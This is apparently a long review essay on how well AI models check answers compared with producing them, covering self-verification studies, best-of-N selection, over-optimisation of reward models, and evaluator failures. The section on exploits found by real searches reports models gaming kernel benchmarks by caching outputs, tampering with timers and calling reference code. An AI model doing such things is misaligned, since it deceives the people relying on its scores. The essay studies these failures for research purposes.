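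Most models gained nothing from checking Sudoku solutions, even though these are easy to check in the complexity theorist's sense. The test used 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids and included explicit instructions for checking them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 2% and did not improve with filtering, while the 72-billion-parameter version went from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained plenty of maths marking but very little Sudoku marking.

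Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models filter their own answers to the school problems, trained the models on the answers they kept, and repeated the process. The gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for small and large models. By then the models' typical answers had improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right had fallen. The models may have failed to recognise rare correct answers and filtered them out, so that training made those answers even rarer.

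### Why a second look by the same model adds little

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study, covering 37 models and nine benchmarks that ranged from 3-SAT and Sudoku to social science exams. The checker reasoned in writing, then judged each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Checking across families generally gave the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

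This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that self-checking improves with scale, but the model families differ. In Lu and colleagues' data, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from checking themselves, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families.

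A made-up example shows why this would matter. Suppose 60% of a model's first drafts are right, and its own check catches three-quarters of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. Of 1,000 drafts, 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and the check catches 300 of the wrong ones. If the model submits every draft, running the check afterwards raises accuracy from 60% to 600 out of 700, or 86%. If the model checks and redrafts while it is solving, it submits only answers that have already passed, so its accuracy starts at 86%. Running the same check again removes nothing, because the remaining errors are the ones it misses. A checker from another model family might catch half of them, which would raise accuracy to 600 out of 650, or 92%.

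Similar reasoning may account for the gap that vanished after a few rounds of training, since the generator learns from each round what the check can detect. The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and four families is a small sample. A separate result from Lu and colleagues supports the explanation indirectly. When the generator and checker came from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers the more similar the two models' solutions were.

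The benefit of checking also varied by task. It was greatest for 3-SAT, Sudoku and two sets of maths problems, and smaller for matrix multiplication and questions about science, social science and common sense. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, though Lu and colleagues say that none exists. However, it saves hardly anything on matrices small enough for a language model to multiply in writing.

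### Better generators make less visible mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what makes an error easy to catch. They had 15 models (14 open ones and GPT-4o) each generate and check answers on 12 benchmarks, which contained 2,347 maths problems and about 2,100 questions on academic knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made a mistake, so the difference can't be explained by the stronger model failing on harder problems.

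The drop makes the check nearly useless. If the checker accepts every right answer, rejecting 68% of wrong ones roughly triples the odds that an accepted answer is right, while rejecting 17% multiplies them by only 1.2.

Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest why stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Weak models tend to contradict themselves somewhere in a wrong solution, and a checker can notice the contradiction. Strong models may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the finished solution is internally consistent. Turner had argued that judging gets harder as a generator learns to exploit its grader, but here it got harder even though none of the generators had any reason to deceive anyone.

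On harder problems, checkers rejected more correct solutions, possibly because they often worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong. Filtering therefore helped little on very hard problems, and it also helped little on very easy ones, where most answers were already right. It helped most with fairly weak generators on problems of moderate difficulty. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the lead of Google's Gemma2-27B over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

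Replacing a weak checker with a strong one didn't help much on the easiest or hardest problems. These models are now old, and a current model would catch many of the errors that GPT-4o missed. But current generators also make subtler errors, and the study gives no reason to expect checkers to improve faster than generators.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied more recent models in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but left the final answer unchanged. They removed an essential step from some solutions, shuffled the steps in others, and made others circular. In other cases, they removed a premise from the problem that the solution relied on. A grader who only works out the answer and checks that it matches will miss all of these flaws.

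Nine reasoning models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But OpenAI's o1 noticed something wrong in only 25% of the damaged solutions and GPT 5 in only 52%, while Claude Fable 5 did best at 83%. The 195 people who took a version of the test with easier problems solved 81% of them and caught 75% of the damaged solutions. People spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading damaged solutions than when solving.

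One problem asks how many trucks a boy has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and says the number must be 20. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. The grading instructions explicitly counted such reasoning as flawed, though a lenient teacher might also have given full marks because the solution does mention that 20 and its double make 60. Experiments on smaller open models suggest that the answer itself sways the verdict. When Sun and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a right answer with that of a wrong one, many verdicts flipped.

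These grading failures matter a great deal when the reasoning is the product, as in an informal proof or a legal argument, but not when a system needs only the final number. A formal proof checker like Lean doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't judge a proof by whether the conclusion looks right.

### Two ways of keeping score

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) found that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. This held across several benchmarks and model families, and the tasks included multiple-choice questions and programming. The models were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct work. Explicit grading criteria helped the models verify answers.

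This result is consistent with the studies in which filtering helps, because a model's grading accuracy doesn't determine whether filtering improves its answers, as in the babysitting problem. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and, when it grades its own answers, accepts 85% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 765 of the 900 right ones and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. It grades 82.5% of the answers correctly, so it is worse at checking than at solving. But 95% of the answers it accepts are right (765 of 805). On a given problem, filtering helps whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, whatever its accuracy at solving.

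Anyone building an evaluator-plus-search system should therefore look at the improvement from filtering. Grading accuracy matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

Studies also measure improvement differently, and the differences can mislead. Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are right, calculating both over a whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, one that the solver always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, compared with half of all answers, for an apparent gain of 17 points. But a system that keeps sampling on each problem until the checker accepts an answer will still get one problem right and one wrong. Lu and colleagues describe their measure as a bound on the possible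 improvement, and in tests on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, it predicted fairly well which pairs would improve most. Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues avoid the false gain by calculating improvement separately for each problem.

The choice of measure explains how a model can grade worse than it solves while filtering still improves its answers. It doesn't explain every result. Lu and colleagues' reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking, even on a measure that tends to make the checker look better, and Sun and colleagues' models failed because their task didn't let them use the shortcut of comparing answers.

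### Code, and who writes the tests

Programs are easy to check if good tests exist. Without them, a second model can compare finished attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves such comparisons by using a finer scoring scale, repeating each judgement and breaking it into separate criteria. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model from a different company, then judged the attempts. It picked the better of two attempts 78.9% of the time, and choosing by its verdicts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%, removing a quarter of the failures. This result fits Lu and colleagues' finding about checkers from other model families.

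A model that could write the tests itself would be even more useful, because running a test takes far less computation than having a model judge an answer. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much worse at writing tests than at judging. In their first task, which requires almost no knowledge, a model sees 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judges the words one at a time or lists all those that fit. Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 at judging but only 0.26 to 0.48 at listing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model includes most of the right items and few wrong ones. When the same models wrote the rule as a short program, they scored about 0.99, so they had understood the rule.

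For code, Chen and colleagues collected 2,464 candidate solutions to 164 programming problems and used a thorough set of tests to determine which were correct. The Qwen models judged these solutions well, with scores between 0.74 and 0.90. But the test suites the models wrote from the problem descriptions accepted only 19–42% of the correct solutions. The suites rejected about 94% or more of the incorrect ones, but a suite that rejects nearly everything would do the same.

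Drawing more candidates can't make up for a test with a wrong expected output, though it normally makes up for an evaluator that is too strict. In a closer look at one model, 70% of its test suites ran without trouble but contained a wrong expected output, so they rejected even the reference solution. A test whose expected output for 2 + 2 is 5 will reject every correct program, however many are sampled. These rejections affect whole problems, whereas the simple cost formula assumes they are spread evenly over draws.

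Chen and colleagues first tried discarding any test suite that rejected a solution known to be correct. This cut the share of correct solutions rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of suites survived. Correcting the expected outputs worked better. For one 14-billion-parameter model, replacing them with the reference solution's outputs raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. So the model had chosen good test inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs. Both remedies need a working solution, which is often what the search is meant to find.

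These models answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost completely closed the gap on the word lists. On test suites, reasoning helped a Claude Opus model a good deal but did not help GPT-5.1.

Answer keys are similarly prone to omissions. In a set of 43,227 scored items from a working product, missing answers outnumbered wrongly included ones ten to one. Models reviewing a key were also much worse at spotting missing entries than wrong ones. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but has to think of a missing one to notice it.

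### Facts

Checking a fact from memory has no obvious advantage over recalling it, because a model needs to know that Paris is the capital of France to do either. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2 model answered 41% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly, and that filtering its own answers changed its accuracy by less than one point. Filtering also changed the smaller models' accuracy by less than one point.

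Davidson and colleagues nonetheless found a gap between confirming facts and producing them. They invented 150 facts about things that don't exist, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight small open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm the facts first. For a while, a model could reliably confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but couldn't name it when asked. With more exposure, the gap closed in most of the models. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the gap reopened because recall collapsed quickly while recognition faded slowly.

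GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern when tested on real facts from 2002 to 2024, some of which have been written about much more than others. The models did best on share prices, less well on basketball scores and worst on winning lottery numbers, and they did better on recent years for all three. The gap between checking and producing was widest for facts with a moderate amount written about them, which a model had seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, checking both claims supports only the person who is right in 70% of cases and only the person who is wrong in 2%.

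With those error rates, a model that filtered its own answers would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87% if its wrong scores were as easy to reject as the ones Davidson and colleagues supplied. Song and colleagues' result suggests that they are harder to reject. A model that wrongly recalls a score of 98–91 does so because it rates that score as likely, and it will probably do the same when it checks. This is only a likely explanation, because the two studies also used different models and questions, but the source of the wrong answers is an important difference between them. Recognition is therefore much less useful for catching a model's own recall errors than for settling disputes between people.

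Models can also keep accepting an outdated answer after learning the new one. Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training on the new version. The models soon stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both answers as correct. The training data didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and news reports often leave this out too. The large models showed traces of the same problem. They were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the given chart position a week earlier or later. An evaluator with this weakness will approve out-of-date answers, and asking for longer reasoning didn't improve overall accuracy.

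Giving a model a source to read changes the task from memory to comprehension, but doesn't reliably make checking easier than answering. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. On three of four benchmarks, they answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several pieces of information. When judging, the models paid three to five times less attention to the passage than when answering, and very little to the answer itself. These results compare accuracies, so the judgements might still have been good enough for filtering. But a checker that pays so little attention to its source is a poor safeguard, though this seems fixable in a way that a false memory isn't.

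### Stories, advice and other open-ended work

Creative writing has no answer key, so measuring a gap requires a judge to decide which story is better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several stories for each prompt and compare them in pairs. GPT-5.2 then compared the story with the most wins to other stories for the same prompt. The chosen stories did better than single drafts even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was consistently bigger for the larger model.

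So a model can choose well among its own stories, at least as judged by GPT-5.2, though two language models may share preferences that human readers don't have. Motwani and colleagues next trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own comparisons and tested the results with human readers. During training, a frozen copy of the original model judged each pair of stories by one criterion, such as plot or character. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half of the total weight. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 71% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

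These results are good evidence of an aesthetic gap, since training used only the model's own judgement and the list of criteria. They apply to short fiction by a small model, which had plenty of room to improve. Judges also disagreed about the size of the improvement. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 69% of comparisons, but Claude 4.5 Opus did so in only 59%, and Claude's checklist scores for the work fell slightly after training. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which even expert readers of creative writing agreed only moderately, and an evaluator can't be much more reliable than the standard people measure it against.

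The judging method also mattered. Motwani and colleagues compared their method with training on a fixed rubric, a list of criteria that a judge turns into one absolute score. With the fixed rubric, the score kept rising after the stories stopped improving. On medical advice, however, absolute scores worked almost as well as pairwise comparisons. Many of the medical criteria have fairly definite answers, such as whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment, while the clarity of a plot is a matter of degree. Open-ended tasks can therefore have quite different generation–verification gaps, and splitting a vague judgement into definite questions can move part of a task from the aesthetic class towards the factual one.

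Conversation shows a similar asymmetry. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares how well models judge and produce language that suits its context, the subject linguists call pragmatics. Many mid-sized and open models were much better at judging such language than at producing it. But their reliability as judges varied across tasks and prompts, so a good result on one kind of conversation is weak evidence of how well a model will judge another.

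Long essays combine these difficulties, and none of these studies directly measured a gap for them. A rubric can check whether an essay covers certain points, but coverage is only part of quality. *RubricRobustness* reports how scores on two popular rubric-based benchmarks changed when experimenters altered the responses. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply. Adding irrelevant material had much less effect, and experimenters often had to change more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by a quarter, which is far more padding than a human editor would accept.

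### Hypotheses and plans

Scientific hypotheses and long-range plans are hard to check because the results people care about most lie in the future. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) points out that real applications usually have no perfect checker to pick the right solution from several candidates. Motwani and colleagues likewise say that many long tasks, including research and multi-step planning, produce results that nobody can verify, although developers already use rubrics to train agents on such tasks.

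Parts of the work are still checkable. A program can confirm that a delivery plan never puts one lorry in two places at once, and a chemist can confirm that a hypothesis doesn't contradict known measurements. These checks rule out bad candidates but don't establish that the lorries will arrive on time or that the hypothesis is true. Someone has to carry out the plan or run the experiment to find out, which can take far longer than proposing it, as in Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli.

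People can also judge a proposal before trying it, but they can't establish how an experiment will turn out just by reviewing the plan. Motwani and colleagues propose judging long projects in stages, for instance by comparing the sources an agent has collected before it writes a report on them. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't show whether good intermediate steps lead to a correct conclusion.

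| Kind of work | What the evaluator checks | What a check costs | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows from earlier ones | Computer time (just under six hours for all of Fermat's Last Theorem), plus care in stating the theorem | Measured: dozens of agents needed 11 days to write that proof |
| Tested code | Whether a program gives the expected outputs for chosen inputs | Usually little computer time per run; most of the labour goes into writing correct tests | Measured for choosing among finished attempts; tests that models write themselves often reject right programs |
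| Factual recall | Whether a statement matches what the model has learned | One short query | Measured for statements that other people supply; absent when older base models filter their own answers |
| Long essays | Which draft is better, or whether it meets a rubric | A few model calls, or hours of expert reading | Measured for short fiction; only argued for in longer work |
| Scientific hypotheses | Whether predictions survive an experiment | From minutes of computing to years of trials | Argued for where tests are quick; absent where a test takes longer than having the idea |
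| Long-range plans | Whether the plan obeys known constraints and would achieve its aim | Little for the constraints; for the aim, usually carrying out the plan | Argued for on the constraints; absent on the outcome |

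## What happens to an evaluator when search is turned on it

An evaluator that improves results when it picks from five answers may not do so when it picks from five thousand. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so as N grows, the outcome depends more on the quality of the few answers the evaluator rates highest. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that with 64 candidates, about half of the answers returned come from the top 1% of scores. An evaluator can be accurate on the other 99% and still pick bad answers, and a test of its average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem.

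### When scores and quality follow bell curves

An evaluator's score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. In the best-behaved case, score and quality are jointly normal with correlation r. Measured in standard deviations from its average, quality then equals r times the score plus random noise that is independent of the score. Choosing by score doesn't favour any particular noise, so the noise averages zero among the winners. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

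r × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

For 100 draws, the expected maximum is about 2.5. On average, a perfect evaluator (r = 1) therefore selects an answer about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while one with r = 0.5 selects an answer about 1.25 above it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proves this formula and reports a simulation that matched it to within 0.007 standard deviations, with up to 16,384 candidates and 100,000 trials per setting.

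More search never hurts in this case, although the optimiser's curse still makes the selected candidates look better than they are. But an evaluator with r = 0.5 needs roughly 2,700 candidates to match what a perfect one achieves with 16.

Outside the normal case, r is a poor guide to how well best-of-N will work. In one of the paper's tests on small programs, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of what a perfect evaluator would have with 4,096 candidates. A language model judging real code had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 candidates. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and this judge ranked programs well even though its scores were coarse and bunched. For this judge, predictions from rank correlation had a median error of about 4%, while predictions from ordinary correlation were off by 79 points.

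### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a very high score is good evidence of quality depends on how often the evaluator makes very large mistakes. Suppose half of all answers are right, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the score is this value plus a random error. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right for three error distributions, all with a scale parameter of 1.

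| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 73% | 53% |

A right answer scores 20 if its error is 19, and a wrong answer scores 20 if its error is 20. With normal errors, 19 is about 300 million times as likely as 20, so the answer is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, 19 is only about 2.7 times as likely as 20. That ratio is the same for every score above 1, so higher scores add no further information. The Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed, which means very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Errors of 19 and 20 are then almost equally likely, and a score of 20 is barely better evidence than no score.

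A larger search selects answers with higher scores, which are further down the table. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for evaluators whose errors are independent of quality, when quality has an upper limit. As the number of candidates, N, grows, the quality of the selected answer approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and falls back to that of a random pick if they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, quality often rises before it falls, so some finite N is best. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear decline at every correlation they tried. With a milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 because the decline comes later. Rising quality therefore doesn't show that a larger search would be safe.

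Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for quality without an upper limit. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, then answers that score above a very high threshold are no better on average than any others. They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, which is mildly reassuring, but they warn that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

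The same theory suggests that best-of-N is safer than some forms of training. A model trained on a heavy-tailed score can in principle reach an enormous average score through very rare outputs while staying close to the original model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N avoids this extreme for a broad class of score distributions, because its score can grow only as a power of ln N. True quality can still fall back to average even when the score is limited in this way.

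Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose a judge's scores for good essays average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while its scores for bad essays average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. To score 8, a good essay has to be 7 standard deviations above the average for its group, while a bad one needs to be only 2.7 above. Almost every essay that scores above 8 is therefore bad. In simulations of this pattern, Gui and colleagues found that a large search could do worse than picking at random, even with an evaluator whose ranking accuracy was 83%.

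### Rare answers with high scores and no value

An evaluator can also work well on nearly all inputs but fail badly on a few unusual ones. Suppose the normal formula holds with r = 0.5, except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator. These answers outscore all others but are 3 standard deviations worse than average. With 100 candidates, the search rarely includes one, and the winner is on average 1.2 standard deviations better than a random pick. This average gain peaks at about 1.3 with 300 to 400 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the search includes at least one of these answers 63% of the time, and the winner is on average 1.2 standard deviations worse than a random pick.

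*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out a similar example exactly, for a small set of possible outputs and up to 4,096 candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10, the true reward of a rare output that the proxy overrates. With a second proxy, whose largest error is on a common output, the true reward falls from the start. Keeping the search small therefore protects only against errors on outputs that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

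### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on a proxy that the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large model. Each smaller model served as a proxy and picked the best of N answers, and the large model's score for the chosen answer was treated as the "true" score.

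They described the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which measures how far best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers from the generator's own. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

If d is the square root of this number, the true score relative to a single draw follows

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that d the whole gain has gone.

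The decline is slow because d grows very slowly with N. If the gain peaked at d = 2, the best number of candidates would be about 147. With 22,000 candidates (d = 3), the system would keep three-quarters of its peak gain, and it would lose all of it only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on a search of 60,000, where it predicted the true score well.

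The expected maximum of N normal draws is about 1.3d for N from ten to 60,000, so with a well-behaved evaluator the score would rise almost linearly with d. The term −bd² measures the departure from linearity. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy saw in training. A proxy might learn, for example, that longer answers are better, and a strong search would then pick answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger proxies had a smaller b. A larger generator gained less from the search because its answers were better to begin with, but its score peaked at almost the same d.

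Later work confirms that true quality can rise and then fall, but it doesn't always. In the simplest test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, where a program's true score came from running it, a learned evaluator's choices improved up to around 512 candidates and then got much worse. In a larger space of programs, a weak evaluator's results levelled off, while a stronger evaluator's were still improving at 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code without running it showed a similar difference. When the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of what perfect selection would have achieved. The stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

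In the broadest test, Gui and colleagues combined 13 reward models with five tasks, using up to 32 candidate answers to each question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on a set of Python programming problems. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 points of accuracy by 32. Three others made results worse whenever there was more than one candidate, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. So Gao and colleagues' curve isn't universal, although 32 candidates are too few to show that the top-scoring answers in the other 59 combinations wouldn't fall below average in a larger search.

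One of the three harmful reward models was a version of Starling 7B, whose scores had looked safely normal to Kwa and colleagues. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores did not help predict which evaluators would fail. The correctness of the top-scoring answers did predict failure, and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it almost as well, but measuring either requires answers whose correctness is already known.

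### Unit tests and the limit on resampling

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, either accept a program or reject it. A system that resamples until the tests accept something doesn't look for the highest score, so more attempts don't make the accepted answers to a particular problem any worse. But they don't make them better either. Iyengar (2026) gives the exact formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If s is the chance that the evaluator accepts a single attempt, then

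success after N attempts = (share of accepted answers that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

If a generator is right 20% of the time and an evaluator gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, the evaluator accepts 26% of answers (s = 26%), and 69% of those are right. The system succeeds 54% of the time with five attempts and 69% with 20. More attempts can't raise that figure, even though at least one of the 20 answers is right 99% of the time.

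In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the evaluator, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. One accepted program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

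They then assigned a penalty to wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more harm than having no program. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they did not count the computation used. The limit is low because the easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, which leaves mostly problems the model can hardly solve, and an accepted answer to one of those is usually a false positive. If only 8% of accepted answers to the remaining problems are right, continuing is a net loss once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a tenth of the value of a right one.

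Iyengar repeated the measurements and confirmed that stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often, which at first seems to contradict the previous finding. On the HumanEval benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. If it is right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, then about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. Because the pass rate for wrong programs changes with the generator, a developer who upgrades the generator has to measure the evaluator's errors again. For reward models, Iyengar found that setting a new acceptance threshold for each generator removed the effect, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust.

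### Exploits found by real searches

Georgiev and colleagues found that when an evaluator checked whether a function was positive only at separate points, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps between them. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but −1 halfway between these points, so an evaluator that tests only at multiples of 0.1 would accept it. One fix is to require the function to be above zero by some margin at each tested point. If the function can't change faster than 2 units per unit of x, a value above 0.1 at every multiple of 0.1 guarantees that it stays positive in between. The evaluator will then reject some valid functions, but it won't accept any that turn negative between the tested points.

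The best-documented exploits come from attempts to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. The task seems ideal for search because an evaluator can compare a kernel's output with that of a slower reference program and time both. Sakana AI released such a system, the AI CUDA Engineer, in 2025. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarises a follow-up study by Lange and colleagues, which found kernels that passed the checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some contained ready-made outputs for particular inputs, and others skipped operations that didn't affect the test results. The errors appeared on valid inputs outside the test set.

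Two other projects from 2025 had similar problems while training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its outputs receive. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that moved their work to a second queue on the processor while the timer measured only the main one. Others stored results and returned them when the same inputs recurred. Still others returned an object that had not yet computed its answer, so the timer stopped before the work was done. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub spotted the last exploit.

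In *Kevin* (2025), some kernels just called the reference program. Others contained broken code and fell back on the reference program when that code failed. The developers then gave zero reward to any kernel that contained certain words, including "try" and "except", which Python programmers use to handle errors. This also rules out legitimate kernels that contain those words, which is usually an acceptable tradeoff.

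*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) flagged 589 agent-written submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for such exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result at the end. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions with ones that reported shorter times. The benchmark detected exploits with runtime checks and a language model that read the code, so the 14.5% excludes any that both methods missed.

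Kernels that tamper with the clock are clearly cheating. The less precise kernels are harder to classify, because some users would accept slightly less accurate results for more speed. Whether such a kernel is an exploit depends on what the person who set the task wanted.

### A correct check of the wrong statement

An evaluator can check its criterion incorrectly, as a timer does when it misses half the work. A sound proof checker never makes this error, but its criterion may still leave out something people wanted. For example, someone who wants a program that sorts a list might specify only that "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

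Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. If a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, the theorem is trivially true, just as every whole number that is both above 5 and below 3 is prime. An automated search is likely to find such a mistake quickly, because the accidental proof is usually much shorter than the intended one. Anthropic's team could confirm that its agents had proved the intended version of Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians already agreed on the theorem's statement. New software often has no agreed statement of what it should do to compare with.

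Proofs about software also have limits that are easy to overlook. A proof that a program never reads outside its memory doesn't show that its answers are right. If the proof covers only inputs up to a certain size, longer inputs might still crash the program. Neither limit is a flaw in the checker, and more search against the same specification wouldn't reveal either one.

People have the same problem with scores. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a study that used AlphaEvolve on three problems, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from its training labels, which can themselves differ from what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball without actually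 grasping it. Even a proxy that predicted those human ratings perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

### Combining several evaluators

One remedy for unreliable evaluators is to take a majority vote among several, which works well if their mistakes are independent. If each of nine evaluators has an independent 30% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, the majority accepts only about 10% of wrong answers. But if all nine accept the same 30% of wrong answers, the majority still accepts 30%.

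Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges, comparing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. On a set of maths problems, the majority accepted slightly more answers of both kinds, and success changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so most votes on them repeated the same mistake. Voting improves the accepted answers only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

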